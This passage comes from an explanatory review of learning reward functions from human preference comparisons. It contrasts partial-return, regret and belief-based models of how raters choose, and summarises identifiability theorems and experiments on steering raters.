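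This failure depends on how the learner treats clips that reach the goal early. Under the true reward, a clip that steps into the goal on its first move beats L 73% of the time. If moves were worth +1, it would score 1 against L's 2 and win only 27% of the time. Such clips can therefore distinguish the two rewards, but only if the dataset contains them and the learner keeps the reward at 0 after the run ends. In Knox and colleagues' episodic grid worlds, the partial-return model performed catastrophically with both human and synthetic labels unless they added a stopgap for the problem.

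Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best when all runs from a given state have the same length. Researchers commonly force tasks to have a fixed length, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because preferences based on partial return can't determine the constant. The regret model doesn't require a fixed length. If each move were worth +1, stepping into the goal would be a mistake because it ends the run, and people who judge by regret would choose differently.

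Single-step clips cause a different problem, because labels based on partial return don't depend on the discount factor. Suppose an agent can take 2 points now and stop, or take nothing now and receive 3 points on the next step. Waiting is worth 2.7 with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes it the better choice, but only 1.5 with a factor of 0.5. The partial return of a single-step clip is its immediate reward, so the labels are the same for both discount factors. Regret depends on the discount factor even for a single step. Taking the 2 points has a regret of 0.7 when the factor is 0.9 and no regret when it is 0.5. This case matters in practice because the best-known systems for tuning language models learn from single-step clips.

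### How noisy comparisons can determine the reward

These results are compatible with the theorem by Skalse and colleagues that Boltzmann choices based on partial return determine the reward of every possible transition. The conclusions differ because the theorem rests on different assumptions about segment lengths, noise and discounting.

Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between segments of any length, including empty ones. Adding a constant to every move's reward can then change the preferences, because a move worth +1 beats an empty segment more than half the time and a move worth −1 does not. Knox and colleagues compare only segments of equal length, so their data contain no such comparisons with an empty segment.

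Skalse and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the discount factor, so it doesn't matter that one-step clips don't reveal it. Finally, they assume that people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, so the learner can infer how far apart two options are in value from how often people choose the worse one. People pick the safe option over a win slightly less often when the win is worth 11 than when it is worth 9, and with unlimited labels a learner can detect the difference.

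When choices are noiseless, the two groups agree. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some tasks a noiseless ranking of segments cannot rule out any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero, such as changing a win from 11 to 9. In another of their tasks, a noiseless ranking determines everything about the rewards except their scale. One action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1 + γ, so taking the first action twice ties with taking the second once, and this tie determines the ratio of the rewards.

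Their results for other kinds of data involve potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. The intermediate potentials cancel along a segment, as the intermediate values did in the formula for regret, so without discounting, a segment's return changes only by the potential of its last state minus that of its first. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The table lists what remains undetermined about the reward even with unlimited choices based on return.

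| What people compare | Choice rule | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Boltzmann | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Complete runs from the task's starting states | Boltzmann | Rewards for steps that no run reaches, and shaping that gives all starting states the same potential |
| Segments of any length | Noiseless | The scale and the rewards for steps that can't happen; in some tasks, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
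| Lotteries over complete runs | Noiseless | The scale, plus whatever Boltzmann choices between complete runs leave open |

Only the noiseless ranking of segments can leave the best policy in the original environment undetermined. Knox and colleagues say that Skalse and colleagues changed the problem so that people compare distributions over trajectories. That is true of the last row of the table, but in the theorem about segments, people compare ordinary pairs, and the noise in their choices provides the information about distances.

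The long mixed segments in Marklund and Van Roy's proof also provide this information, even when people never make mistakes. If the agent could gamble repeatedly, a segment with one win and one loss would have a total reward of 1 if a win gives 11, and −1 if it gives 9. Comparing it with a segment of two safe choices would show whether the gamble is worthwhile. No such mixed segment exists in the counterexample by Knox and colleagues, because each gamble ends the run.

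### How much the noise helps in practice

Even if people follow the Boltzmann rule, they may make too few mistakes for a learner to recover the reward. With a temperature of 1, people pick the safe option over a win about 2 times in 100,000 if the win has a reward of 11, and about 12 times if it has a reward of 9. The learner's choice between gambling and playing safe would depend on this difference of about ten reversed labels. Collecting the 100,000 labels would take 83 to 139 hours at three to five seconds per comparison.

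The reward is much harder to recover when raters sometimes answer at random. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, about 5% of the labels favour the safe option in both cases, and the two rates differ by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. This difference would reach two standard errors only with roughly 20 million labels. The learner would also need to know the rate of random answers very precisely, because a reward of 11 for a win with 10.02% random answers produces almost the same labels as a reward of 9 with 10%.

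Noise is far more informative when it is large relative to the rewards. If all the rewards in the gamble were a tenth as large, people would pick the safe option 25% of the time over a win of 1.1 and 29% of the time over a win of 0.9. About 500 labels would then be enough to separate the two rates by two standard errors. Mistakes therefore help to measure small differences in reward but are too rare to help with large ones.

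Knox and colleagues call reliance on noise an "undesirable crutch", because researchers usually include noise in the model to represent human error. An algorithm that relies on this noise needs people to make errors at exactly the right rates. Skalse and colleagues also caution that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the distances between rewards.

### What regret leaves undetermined

Regret-based choices determine the optimal policies but not the reward. Suppose the corridor's optimal advantages serve as a new reward function, which gives 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left. The highest return from any cell is then 0, which an agent gets by walking right. Since V* is 0 everywhere, each action's advantage under the new reward equals its reward, 0 for right and −2 for left, and these are the same advantages as under the original reward.

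The same holds in any environment, as Knox and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper on mistaking advantage for reward. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, so when A* is used as the reward, V* is 0 everywhere and A* is its own optimal advantage function. Every segment then has the same regret under A* as under the true reward, and no number of regret-based choices can distinguish the two.

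Using A* in this way shapes the true reward with V* as the potential. In the corridor, a step right raises V* by 1, so the reward for that step becomes −1 + 1 = 0. A step left lowers V* by 1, so its reward becomes −1 − 1 = −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that optimal advantages determine neither the potential shaping nor how an action's average reward is divided among its possible next states.

None of this matters while the corridor stays the same. But suppose that a step left from cell 0, which used to bump the agent into a wall and leave it where it was, now takes it straight to the goal. The old advantage of that step was −1, because the agent wasted a move but had nothing to undo. From cell 1, the two routes to the goal now earn the following totals:

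| Route from cell 1 | True reward | Old A* used as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, through the new opening | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Right, along the corridor | −4 | 0 |

Under the true reward, the agent should go left. An agent that maximises the old A* will go right, because the −2 for stepping left from cell 1 still includes the penalty for walking back, even though the agent no longer needs to walk back.

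A* gives the wrong answer because it depends only on the current state and the action, and its values were calculated with the old next state. Shaping alone doesn't cause this mistake. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a shaped reward preserves the ranking of runs from the same state under any transition probabilities, as long as the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. With V* as the potential, the reward for the new step from cell 0 to the goal would be −1 + 0 − (−5) = 4. The route to the left would then total −2 + 4 = 2, which is more than the 0 for going right.

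Choices between clips of the old corridor can't determine the reward for the step from cell 0 to the goal, because no clip showed it. This is also true under the partial return model, since the theorem by Skalse and colleagues covers only steps that can happen. However, a learner that has correctly inferred a reward of −1 for every other move only has to guess that the reward for the new one is also −1. A learner that has inferred A* and uses it to plan a new route also has the wrong reward for some of the old moves.

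Changing the odds of an outcome can cause the same kind of failure. The lottery ticket from the section on regret costs 2 points and has a 1% chance of paying 100, so it loses 1 point on average. Regret-based choices are the same under this reward as under a flat reward of −1 for buying a ticket, whatever the outcome. If the chance of winning rises to 5%, buying a ticket earns +3 on average under the true reward but still −1 under the flat one.

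Skalse and Abate prove that such failures can be as bad as possible. They measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently two reward functions rank policies. If the data don't determine how an action's reward is divided among next states, two reward functions that fit the data can be at a distance of 1 once the transition probabilities change, even in only one state. They prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor when the data don't determine shaping. In the earlier choice between 2 points now and 3 points later, someone with a discount factor of 0.9 has an advantage of −0.7 for taking the 2 points and 0 for waiting. An agent that uses these advantages as rewards will wait even if its own discount factor is 0.5, although the true reward would then favour taking the 2 points.

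These are worst cases among all possible reward functions, and a learner that considers fewer of them may do better. Suppose the learner assumes that the corridor's reward consists of a fixed penalty per move and a bonus for reaching the goal. A* doesn't have this form, so the learner can't infer it by mistake. A step left wastes two moves, so its advantage of −2 implies a penalty of 1 per move. The size of the bonus remains unknown, but both routes earn it, so the agent correctly goes left when the opening appears. Skalse and Abate discuss such restrictions and warn that they help only if the true reward satisfies them and the learner always returns a reward that does.

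### Shared starting states and runs that end

The Alignment Theorem guarantees that the bootstrapped-return model recovers the reward up to scale and an added constant, but it assumes that people compare all possible segments. If they only compare segments that begin in the same state, their preferences leave potential shaping undetermined under this model too.

Without discounting, shaping the reward with any potential Φ and subtracting Φ from the person's value estimates V changes a segment's score only by −Φ(first state). The segment's partial return rises by Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), while the value of its last state falls by Φ(last state). The change in score cancels if both segments being compared start in the same state.

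For a well-informed viewer of the corridor, using V* as the potential changes the reward to A* and the value estimates to 0. Comparisons between trajectories with the same start can't distinguish a viewer who wants a short route and looks ahead from one who dislikes steps to the left in themselves and expects no later reward. If the learner adopts the second explanation and the opening at cell 0 appears, the agent will again walk the wrong way.

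Comparisons from different starting states resolve this ambiguity. A viewer who wants a short route picks R over L 88% of the time, while one who dislikes steps to the left picks R 98% of the time. A designer who gives both clips the same starting state to make them easier to compare would lose this information.

Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension that adds a learned quantity for the starting state. Under this extension, preferences could not determine the shaping, whichever trajectories were compared, because the learned quantity could rise by Φ(first state) and exactly offset the change in the score. Like the regret model, the extended model could then not distinguish the true reward from A*.

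The theorem also assumes that runs last forever. An episodic task can satisfy it if the goal counts as a state where the agent rests forever and earns 0 per step. If people compare segments of all lengths, the learner can also rule out a constant added to every reward. A one-step segment of the agent resting at the goal has the same score as an empty segment there, so people choose each half the time, which is possible only if resting has a reward of 0.

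Preferences between clips of equal length can't determine the constant, because it adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't change V. The grid experiment by Marklund and Van Roy used only clips of equal length and measured the error after rescaling, so it doesn't show whether the learner found the right constant. An error in the constant made no difference in their grid, where the robot was supposed to stay in the corner forever.

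Adding a constant to every reward could change what the agent does in the corridor. Suppose the learner assigns a reward of +1 to each move and +2 to each step of resting at the goal. An agent that keeps collecting rewards after it arrives will still head for the goal. But if the training program ends the run there, the agent will earn more by pacing back and forth forever. The designer can avoid this by subtracting the learned reward for resting from every reward, which turns the +1 for each move back into −1. But the learner can estimate the reward for resting only if some clips continue after the agent reaches the goal.

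## Which model fits the choices people make

The guarantees in the previous section only help if people choose the way the model assumes. This is hard to check, because a researcher who doesn't know what people want can usually find some reward function that explains their choices. If someone reliably picks R over L in the corridor, for example, a partial-return model can fit that choice with a lower reward for steps to the left. A fair test requires knowing people's reward function in advance, so Knox and colleagues taught people one before asking them to compare clips.

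### The delivery task

Subjects saw a ten-by-ten grid where a van makes a delivery, moving one cell at a time. Moving onto ordinary road costs $1, and moving onto brick costs $2. A coin in the new cell adds $1, and a roadblock takes away another $1. Coins never disappear, but at best they cancel the cost of the road, so circling over one earns nothing. Reaching the destination pays $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the run. From every cell, the best plan is to reach the destination.

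The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The instructions described rewards as dollars and the goal as the best financial outcome for the van. Subjects drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then twice on the real map. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

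They also discarded 93 of the 143 subjects. Of these, 58 scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs. Both models predict that people avoid sheep, so the second filter doesn't obviously favour either. But the people who remained understood the task well, and the regret model depends on this more than partial return does.

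Knox and colleagues chose from nearly 30 million possible pairs of clips and deliberately included many for which the two models predict opposite preferences. This makes the test more sensitive, but the gap between the models would probably be smaller on pairs drawn at random.

### How well each model predicted the choices

Each model used the true reward function, and the researchers fitted only a scaling factor, which sets how noisy the choices are. They fitted it on nine tenths of the data, measured the cross-entropy loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. The last column of the table converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answers people chose.

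| Model | Mean loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Freely weighted | 0.548 | 58% |

The partial return and regret models differ only slightly in how well they predict any single choice, but over all 1,812 choices, the regret model makes the data about 10^37 times as probable as the partial return model does. That ratio overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the answers as independent, when each subject gave about 36 of them. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

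No model could have come close to a loss of zero, because people's choices are noisy and every "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69. The freely weighted model gives a better idea of what was achievable. It scores a clip by a weighted sum of V* of the first state, the partial return and V* of the last state, with weights fitted to the data. The partial return model achieved 50% of this model's improvement over guessing, and the regret model achieved 83%.

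A second test doesn't depend on the shape of the choice rule. Knox and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the first clip earned exactly $1 less than the second and pairs in which it earned exactly $2 less. In both groups, people chose the first clip more often the more it improved the van's position compared with the other clip (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). If people only added up the money, they would have chosen the first clip equally often throughout each group.

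The fitted weights show what people paid attention to. The table scales them so that the weight on partial return is 1.

| Model | V* of first state | Partial return | V* of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return with V = V* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it made on the way. They also allowed for where it started, but only about half as much as the regret model predicts. Knox and colleagues note that these weights are closer to regret than to partial return. The weights are also almost exactly midway between regret and the bootstrapped return of someone with correct expectations. The paper's table of losses omits that version of bootstrapped return, so it's unclear whether it or regret predicts the choices better.

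People's choices were also much noisier than those of the simulated raters in earlier sections. Before scaling, the fitted weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32, so an extra $1 of partial return raises an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to only 58%. With these weights, people would pick R over L in the corridor 73% of the time, compared with 98% under the regret model at a temperature of 1.

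### Whether mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule

The same data provide a limited check on the choice rule. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Knox and colleagues added a probability of random answers to each model and fitted that probability to the data, starting from 1%, 10% or 50%. To their surprise, this didn't lower any model's loss.

The filtering may explain this. Random answers are easiest to detect when one clip is far better than the other, such as when only one shows the van hitting a sheep. But the researchers had already removed everyone who got such a pair wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how often unscreened raters press the wrong button.

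The plain Boltzmann rule also gives ties a probability of zero, although subjects could answer "same". The fit used a single scale for all 50 people, so it can't show whether some chose more consistently than others. Knox and colleagues expect people to deviate from any simple model, including theirs.

### Policies learned from the human labels

The purpose of predicting choices is to learn a good reward function, so the researchers also hid the true reward and tried to learn it from the human labels. They split the 1,812 preferences at random into equal parts, learned a reward function from each part, and measured how well the resulting policy performed on the true reward. With 18 to 91 preferences per part, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With 181 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's average return was almost always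 higher. The difference in returns was statistically significant for parts of 36 to 362 preferences, but not for parts of 18 (p = 0.076).

The freely weighted model predicted people's choices best, but the regret model produced near-optimal policies at least as often at every training set size. It also matched or beat the bootstrapped return with V = V*, which is some evidence for keeping the starting state in the score.

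Knox and colleagues then tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same prices. The two models did about equally well at four of the seven training-set sizes, and the regret model did better at the other three. With training sets of 91 or 362 preferences, the partial-return model failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as the regret model. Both models only had to learn weights for six known features, which makes it harder to mistake the optimal advantage function, A*, for the reward. The test therefore doesn't show how well an unrestricted reward would transfer.

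The partial-return model did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. With only the 1,437 preferences from the first round, the regret model's policy scored 0.999, close to optimal, and the partial-return model's scored −12.7, far worse than random.

The second round added pairs in which only one clip ended the run. It also added pairs in which both clips showed the same ending, but one reached it a step or two earlier and then stood still without penalty. Without these early endings, the labels couldn't determine the constant discussed in the previous section. Removing only the pairs with early endings from the full dataset made the partial-return score fall back to −12.7.

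The comparison on the full dataset therefore favours partial return. However, the −12.7 reflects a known gap in the data more than a failure of partial return to describe people's choices. Researchers who use partial return also often deal with the constant in other ways, such as normalising the learned reward.

### What one small grid cannot settle

Moves on the delivery map are deterministic, so the data can't distinguish the regret model from the model based on change in expected return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count the data as support for both models.

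The subjects had also just learned the prices and driven the van themselves, so their expectations about what would happen next were fairly accurate. Marklund and Van Roy designed their model for raters whose expectations are wrong, and these data don't test that case. The wording of the goal may also have mattered. Telling subjects that the van should end up with the best financial outcome gives them a reason to think about where it is heading, whereas Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they saw.

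Finally, the clips came from a list of every possible three-move path rather than from a particular agent, so subjects couldn't judge how a familiar agent would continue, which is what Assmus and colleagues assume raters do. The group that proposed the regret model ran the study, which covers only one map and one clip length.

### Evidence from robots

Other groups have run few tests, and the ones described here don't compare regret with partial return directly. In a robotics experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animations with each segment's total reward displayed above it, as a guide for close calls. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the segment with the lower total, even though they didn't have to add up the rewards themselves. The paper's explanation is that a segment can score well yet look clumsy or indirect. The result covers only five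 people and one kind of comparison, and it doesn't show which other score they were using.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the sum itself. Partial return gives every step the same weight, as *PrefO2O* (2026) still does, and each step's reward depends only on the current state and action. Kim and colleagues doubted both assumptions. Raters watch a clip in order, so earlier events can affect how they see later ones, and psychologists have found that people's judgments depend heavily on remarkable moments. Their score is

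score of a segment = Σ w_t r_t

where r_t can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight w_t can depend on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns both from the labels. If all the weights are equal and the rewards ignore the past, the score reduces to partial return.

The researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves. They then trained robots on the learned rewards and compared the results with those from two simpler models and from the true reward. The table shows average scores, which for the robot arm are success rates in percent.

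| Tasks | True reward | Preference Transformer | History, equal weights | Partial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 49.4 | 24.3 | 20.2 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 84.4 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 62.4 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 74.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 |

Preference Transformer's advantage is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from describing people better. Preference Transformer also performed well when a program labelled the clips by summed reward, so its network may learn better from few labels. The model with history and equal weights also used an older kind of network, so it's hard to tell what Preference Transformer's weights contributed.

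The labels themselves are more direct evidence. Kim and colleagues compared their own choices with the program's and found high rates of disagreement in all the tasks. In their maze example, the human rater's choice reflected which way the robot was heading and the program's did not, much as partial return doesn't distinguish L from R. This counts against summing the benchmark's reward, but it doesn't favour weighted sums over regret, which also depends on direction. Kim and colleagues didn't test a regret model, though they suggested combining one with theirs. The comparison of Preference Transformer with Contrastive Preference Learning described earlier gave mixed results, and it measured how well robots performed rather than how raters chose.

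One result points to a limit that partial return, regret and bootstrapped return share. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a double backflip. A reward that depended only on the current state and action failed, because the robot's position in mid-air doesn't show how many times it has turned over. Any model built on such a reward would have the same problem unless the state included a count of the turns.

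### What raters believe about the agent

The regret model assumes that people judge an action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to swerve now and then has good reason to prefer the inland road.

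Their belief-based model replaces the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy that the rater imagines the agent will follow after training:

score of a segment = Σ A^belief(s, a), summed over its steps

To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers randomly divided 259 people into three groups. The first group watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and safely overtake a slower car, the second watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, the car followed the same route for the same length of time, once quickly and once cautiously. In one pair, it overtook a slow car near a bridge in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

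After attention checks and random removals to equalise the groups, 46 people remained in each. The researchers averaged only the answers each person gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crash will be more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

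Partial return and regret cannot easily explain this result, because the opening video did not change the rewards in the clips or the best way to drive. Bootstrapped return can explain it, since V may include an expectation that the car will crash. The result also fits the behaviour of the dog trainers described earlier.

The result could have other explanations, however. A crash may make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the answers of those who had seen the crash as more worried about safety. But people who have just watched a crash would probably write such answers even if their view of this car hadn't changed. The video may also have changed which answers people felt sure about, and the analysis kept only those. The instructions told every group that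 their answers would be used to improve a self-driving car, which encouraged people to think about what it would learn. The study shows that a single video can shift people's choices, but it doesn't show what raters assume about an agent when they see no video.

### Which beliefs are best

Dandekar and colleagues also ask what raters should believe about how the agent will act. They define the best belief as the one whose labels lead to the best trained policy for a given set of clips. If raters give unlimited, error-free labels and the agent can carry out any policy, they should assume it will act optimally, as the regret model does. If the agent is limited, they should judge by what it can achieve.

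A theorem limits the loss in expected return from a rater's wrong belief, assuming single-step clips, noiseless labels and a policy that follows every label. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With an error of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 20, which allows for an agent that makes the same mistake at every step. If the agent spends only 1% of its discounted time in the state where the rater is wrong, the loss is at most 0.2.

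The researchers then simulated an agent on a grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent made a random move a fixed share of the time, and the simulated raters made an assumption about that share, which could be wrong. The researchers trained the agent on the raters' labels using Contrastive Preference Learning. The table shows the average return.

| Random moves the rater assumes | Agent makes 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
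|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

For three of the four agents, the result was best when raters had correct beliefs about the agent. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which did better when raters assumed it made none. Wrongly assuming a perfect agent never lowered the result by more than 1.1 points compared with correct beliefs, while expecting mistakes from a perfect agent lowered it by 4.4 to 6.2 points.

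## Whether people can be led to choose as a model assumes

When raters don't choose as a model assumes, a designer can look for a better model or try to change how the raters answer. Christiano and colleagues tried to influence their raters by telling them to judge only the events in each clip, but they didn't measure whether the instruction worked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five experiments to find out how far a designer can steer people towards a chosen model.

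Researchers give two reasons for trying to lead people to choose as a model assumes. First, people differ from one another and from any simple formula, so even the best model will describe them imperfectly. Second, a perfect description of human choice might be awkward for an algorithm to use. Partial return, for example, takes far less computation than regret, but regret-based choices always determine the optimal policies. A designer could pick the model with the most useful properties and then get raters to follow it. The aim is to change how raters turn what they want into answers without changing what they want.

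### Five experiments

Most of the experiments used the delivery task from the 2022 human dataset. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards one model. Everyone learned the rewards and drove the van before comparing clips.

The researchers measured conformity by giving the target model the true reward and calculating its cross-entropy loss on each group's answers. They also counted how often the answers matched the noiseless version of the model. They measured the quality of the learned reward by fitting the target model to training sets of various sizes, as in the 2022 study, and counting how often the resulting policy was near-optimal. They compared these counts by eye, without a significance test.

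The table compares each steered group with its control group. The p-values are for the difference in loss.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (steered / control) | Matches, control | Matches, steered | p | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | < 0.01 | Better |
| Showed each clip's score | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | < 0.01 | Better |
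| Trained people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | < 0.01 | Worse |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | < 0.01 | Better |
| Trained people, then switched tasks | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | < 0.01 | Better |
| Trained people, then switched tasks | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | > 0.05 | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | < 0.05 | Better |
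| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | 0.69 | Better |
| Question only, random transitions | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | 0.88 | Better |
| Question only, random transitions | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | 0.41 | Mixed |

Transitions were deterministic in the first four experiments, so their results for regret apply equally to change in expected return.

### Showing people the scores

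In the first experiment, the partial-return group saw each clip's total reward during the comparisons. The regret group saw the most the van could have earned from its starting point, the most it could still earn after the moves shown, and the difference between them, labeled "opportunity cost". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't tell anyone to use these numbers. The table counts only participants from the first of two rounds of data collection. The two rounds together had 64 people in the partial-return group, 65 in the regret group and 50 in the control group.

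Seeing a model's score made people's answers much more consistent with that model, though about a quarter still didn't match it. A real project couldn't use this method, because calculating the scores requires the reward function that the project is trying to learn. The researchers present it as a test of how susceptible people are to influence.

### Training people to calculate the score

The second experiment replaced the displayed numbers with lessons. The partial-return group learned to work out a clip's "score so far". They compared six practice pairs without guidance, read the rule and a worked example, and compared six more pairs with feedback. They then read a warning against choosing a path because the van looked likely to earn more later, and practised on six final pairs. All the practice clips came from other maps.

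The regret group was similarly taught about the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus V\* of the last state. The researchers left out V\* of the first state because both clips in a pair always began in the same state. In effect, this group learned to calculate bootstrapped return as someone with correct expectations would.

The training groups also answered a different question from the control group. The partial-return group had to say which path had the highest score so far, while the control group had to say which path they preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the wording.

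Both kinds of training increased conformity, but the partial-return group's answers produced poor reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the choice of clips. Answers based on partial return can't determine a constant added to every reward unless some clips end early. The researchers had picked such clips by hand for the first experiment, but here they mostly used random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a clip that ended early.

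To test this explanation, they added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early and the other didn't end. A program labeled these pairs by their partial return under the true reward. The partial-return model then produced near-optimal policies more often for every group and training-set size, while the regret model's results barely changed. This supports the explanation that raters can follow a model closely and still give an algorithm too little information to learn from, although the extra labels were also free of human error.

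### Carrying the lesson to a new task

A designer who doesn't know a task's reward function can't give raters feedback on their calculations for that task, but could first train them on a toy task with known rewards. The third experiment tested this by training people on the delivery task and then asking them to compare clips of a spaceship travelling to Earth. An ordinary move subtracted 5 points, an asteroid field subtracted 15, the worst ending subtracted 100, and a gold nugget added 3.

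Partial-return training carried over well, with 86% of answers matching the model. Regret training had no measurable effect on conformity. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second task tired people out. On a scale from 1 to 7, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. The regret group rated their ability to work out the score at 4.6, compared with 6.0. Both differences were significant at the 5% level.

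The low confidence seems more informative than the fatigue, since 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. To find the biggest possible final score, people had to plan a good route through an unfamiliar map, whereas to find the score so far they only had to add up three moves. The control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, since people seem to do this naturally.

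The regret group's answers still led to better reward functions than the control group's. Without a gain in conformity to explain it, this improvement could easily be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Changing the wording of the question is the easiest intervention, and it doesn't require a known reward function. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers chose the last two wordings by ranked-choice voting among themselves. They rejected others, such as asking which path an expert would be more likely to take.

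Asking about immediate outcomes moved people towards partial return, though less than training did. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect. Both groups' answers produced better reward functions than the control group's.

The fifth experiment added the random tunnels from the section on regret, so that regret and change in expected return gave different predictions. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, wherever the van came out. The researchers reused the decision-making question for regret. For change in expected return, they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up.

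Neither question significantly increased conformity to its target. But the question meant to promote change in expected return significantly increased conformity to the regret model instead (p < 0.05 in the main text and p < 0.01 in the appendix). Perhaps "to start with" made people imagine choosing a path before they knew how it would turn out, which is how regret evaluates a decision. This result could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran many comparisons on small groups. Either way, a designer can't assume that a question will have the effect its wording suggests.

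### How people chose without steering

In all four deterministic experiments, regret matched the control groups' answers more often than partial return did, which is further evidence of how people choose when nobody steers them.

The first of these control groups may add little to the 2022 study, because the two may share most of their data. Both have 50 people over two rounds and almost the same number of answers (1,793 and 1,812). People in that control group also answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", which arguably invites them to judge decisions.

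The later control groups are more informative. They came from a different recruitment site, answered a more neutral question, and mostly saw random clips instead of ones chosen to make the models' predictions differ. The interface also showed them the score so far while they learned to drive, which should have favoured partial return if it had any effect. Regret still matched 69% to 73% of their answers, compared with 54% to 60% for partial return. Even people asked about immediate outcomes still considered where the van ended up.

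However, both clips in these pairs began in the same state, so we can't use the answers to tell regret from a well-informed person's bootstrapped return. The tunnel experiment doesn't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes, either. Without steering, change in expected return matched 67.8% of answers and regret matched 65.9%, a negligible difference with ten people.

### Small groups and known rewards

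Ten people gave all of the roughly 500 answers in a training group, but the significance tests treat each pair of clips as a separate observation. One unusual person could noticeably shift a group's results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the number of pairs by dividing the data from the first experiment into smaller and smaller parts, looking for the smallest size at which the target model always made the steered answers at least 100 times as likely as the control answers. But those parts mixed answers from dozens of people, and showing scores had a much stronger effect than changing the question. Experiments of this size could easily miss a modest effect of wording.

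The researchers also removed many people for misunderstanding the task or preferring a clip with the worst ending. They removed 33 of 60 in the first question experiment. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people who remained may therefore have differed between groups despite random assignment.

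Steering might also work simply by teaching people the rewards more thoroughly. The researchers reply that a group that understood the rewards better should fit both models better, but each steered group in the original three experiments best fitted the model it was steered toward. They had also removed people who didn't understand the task.

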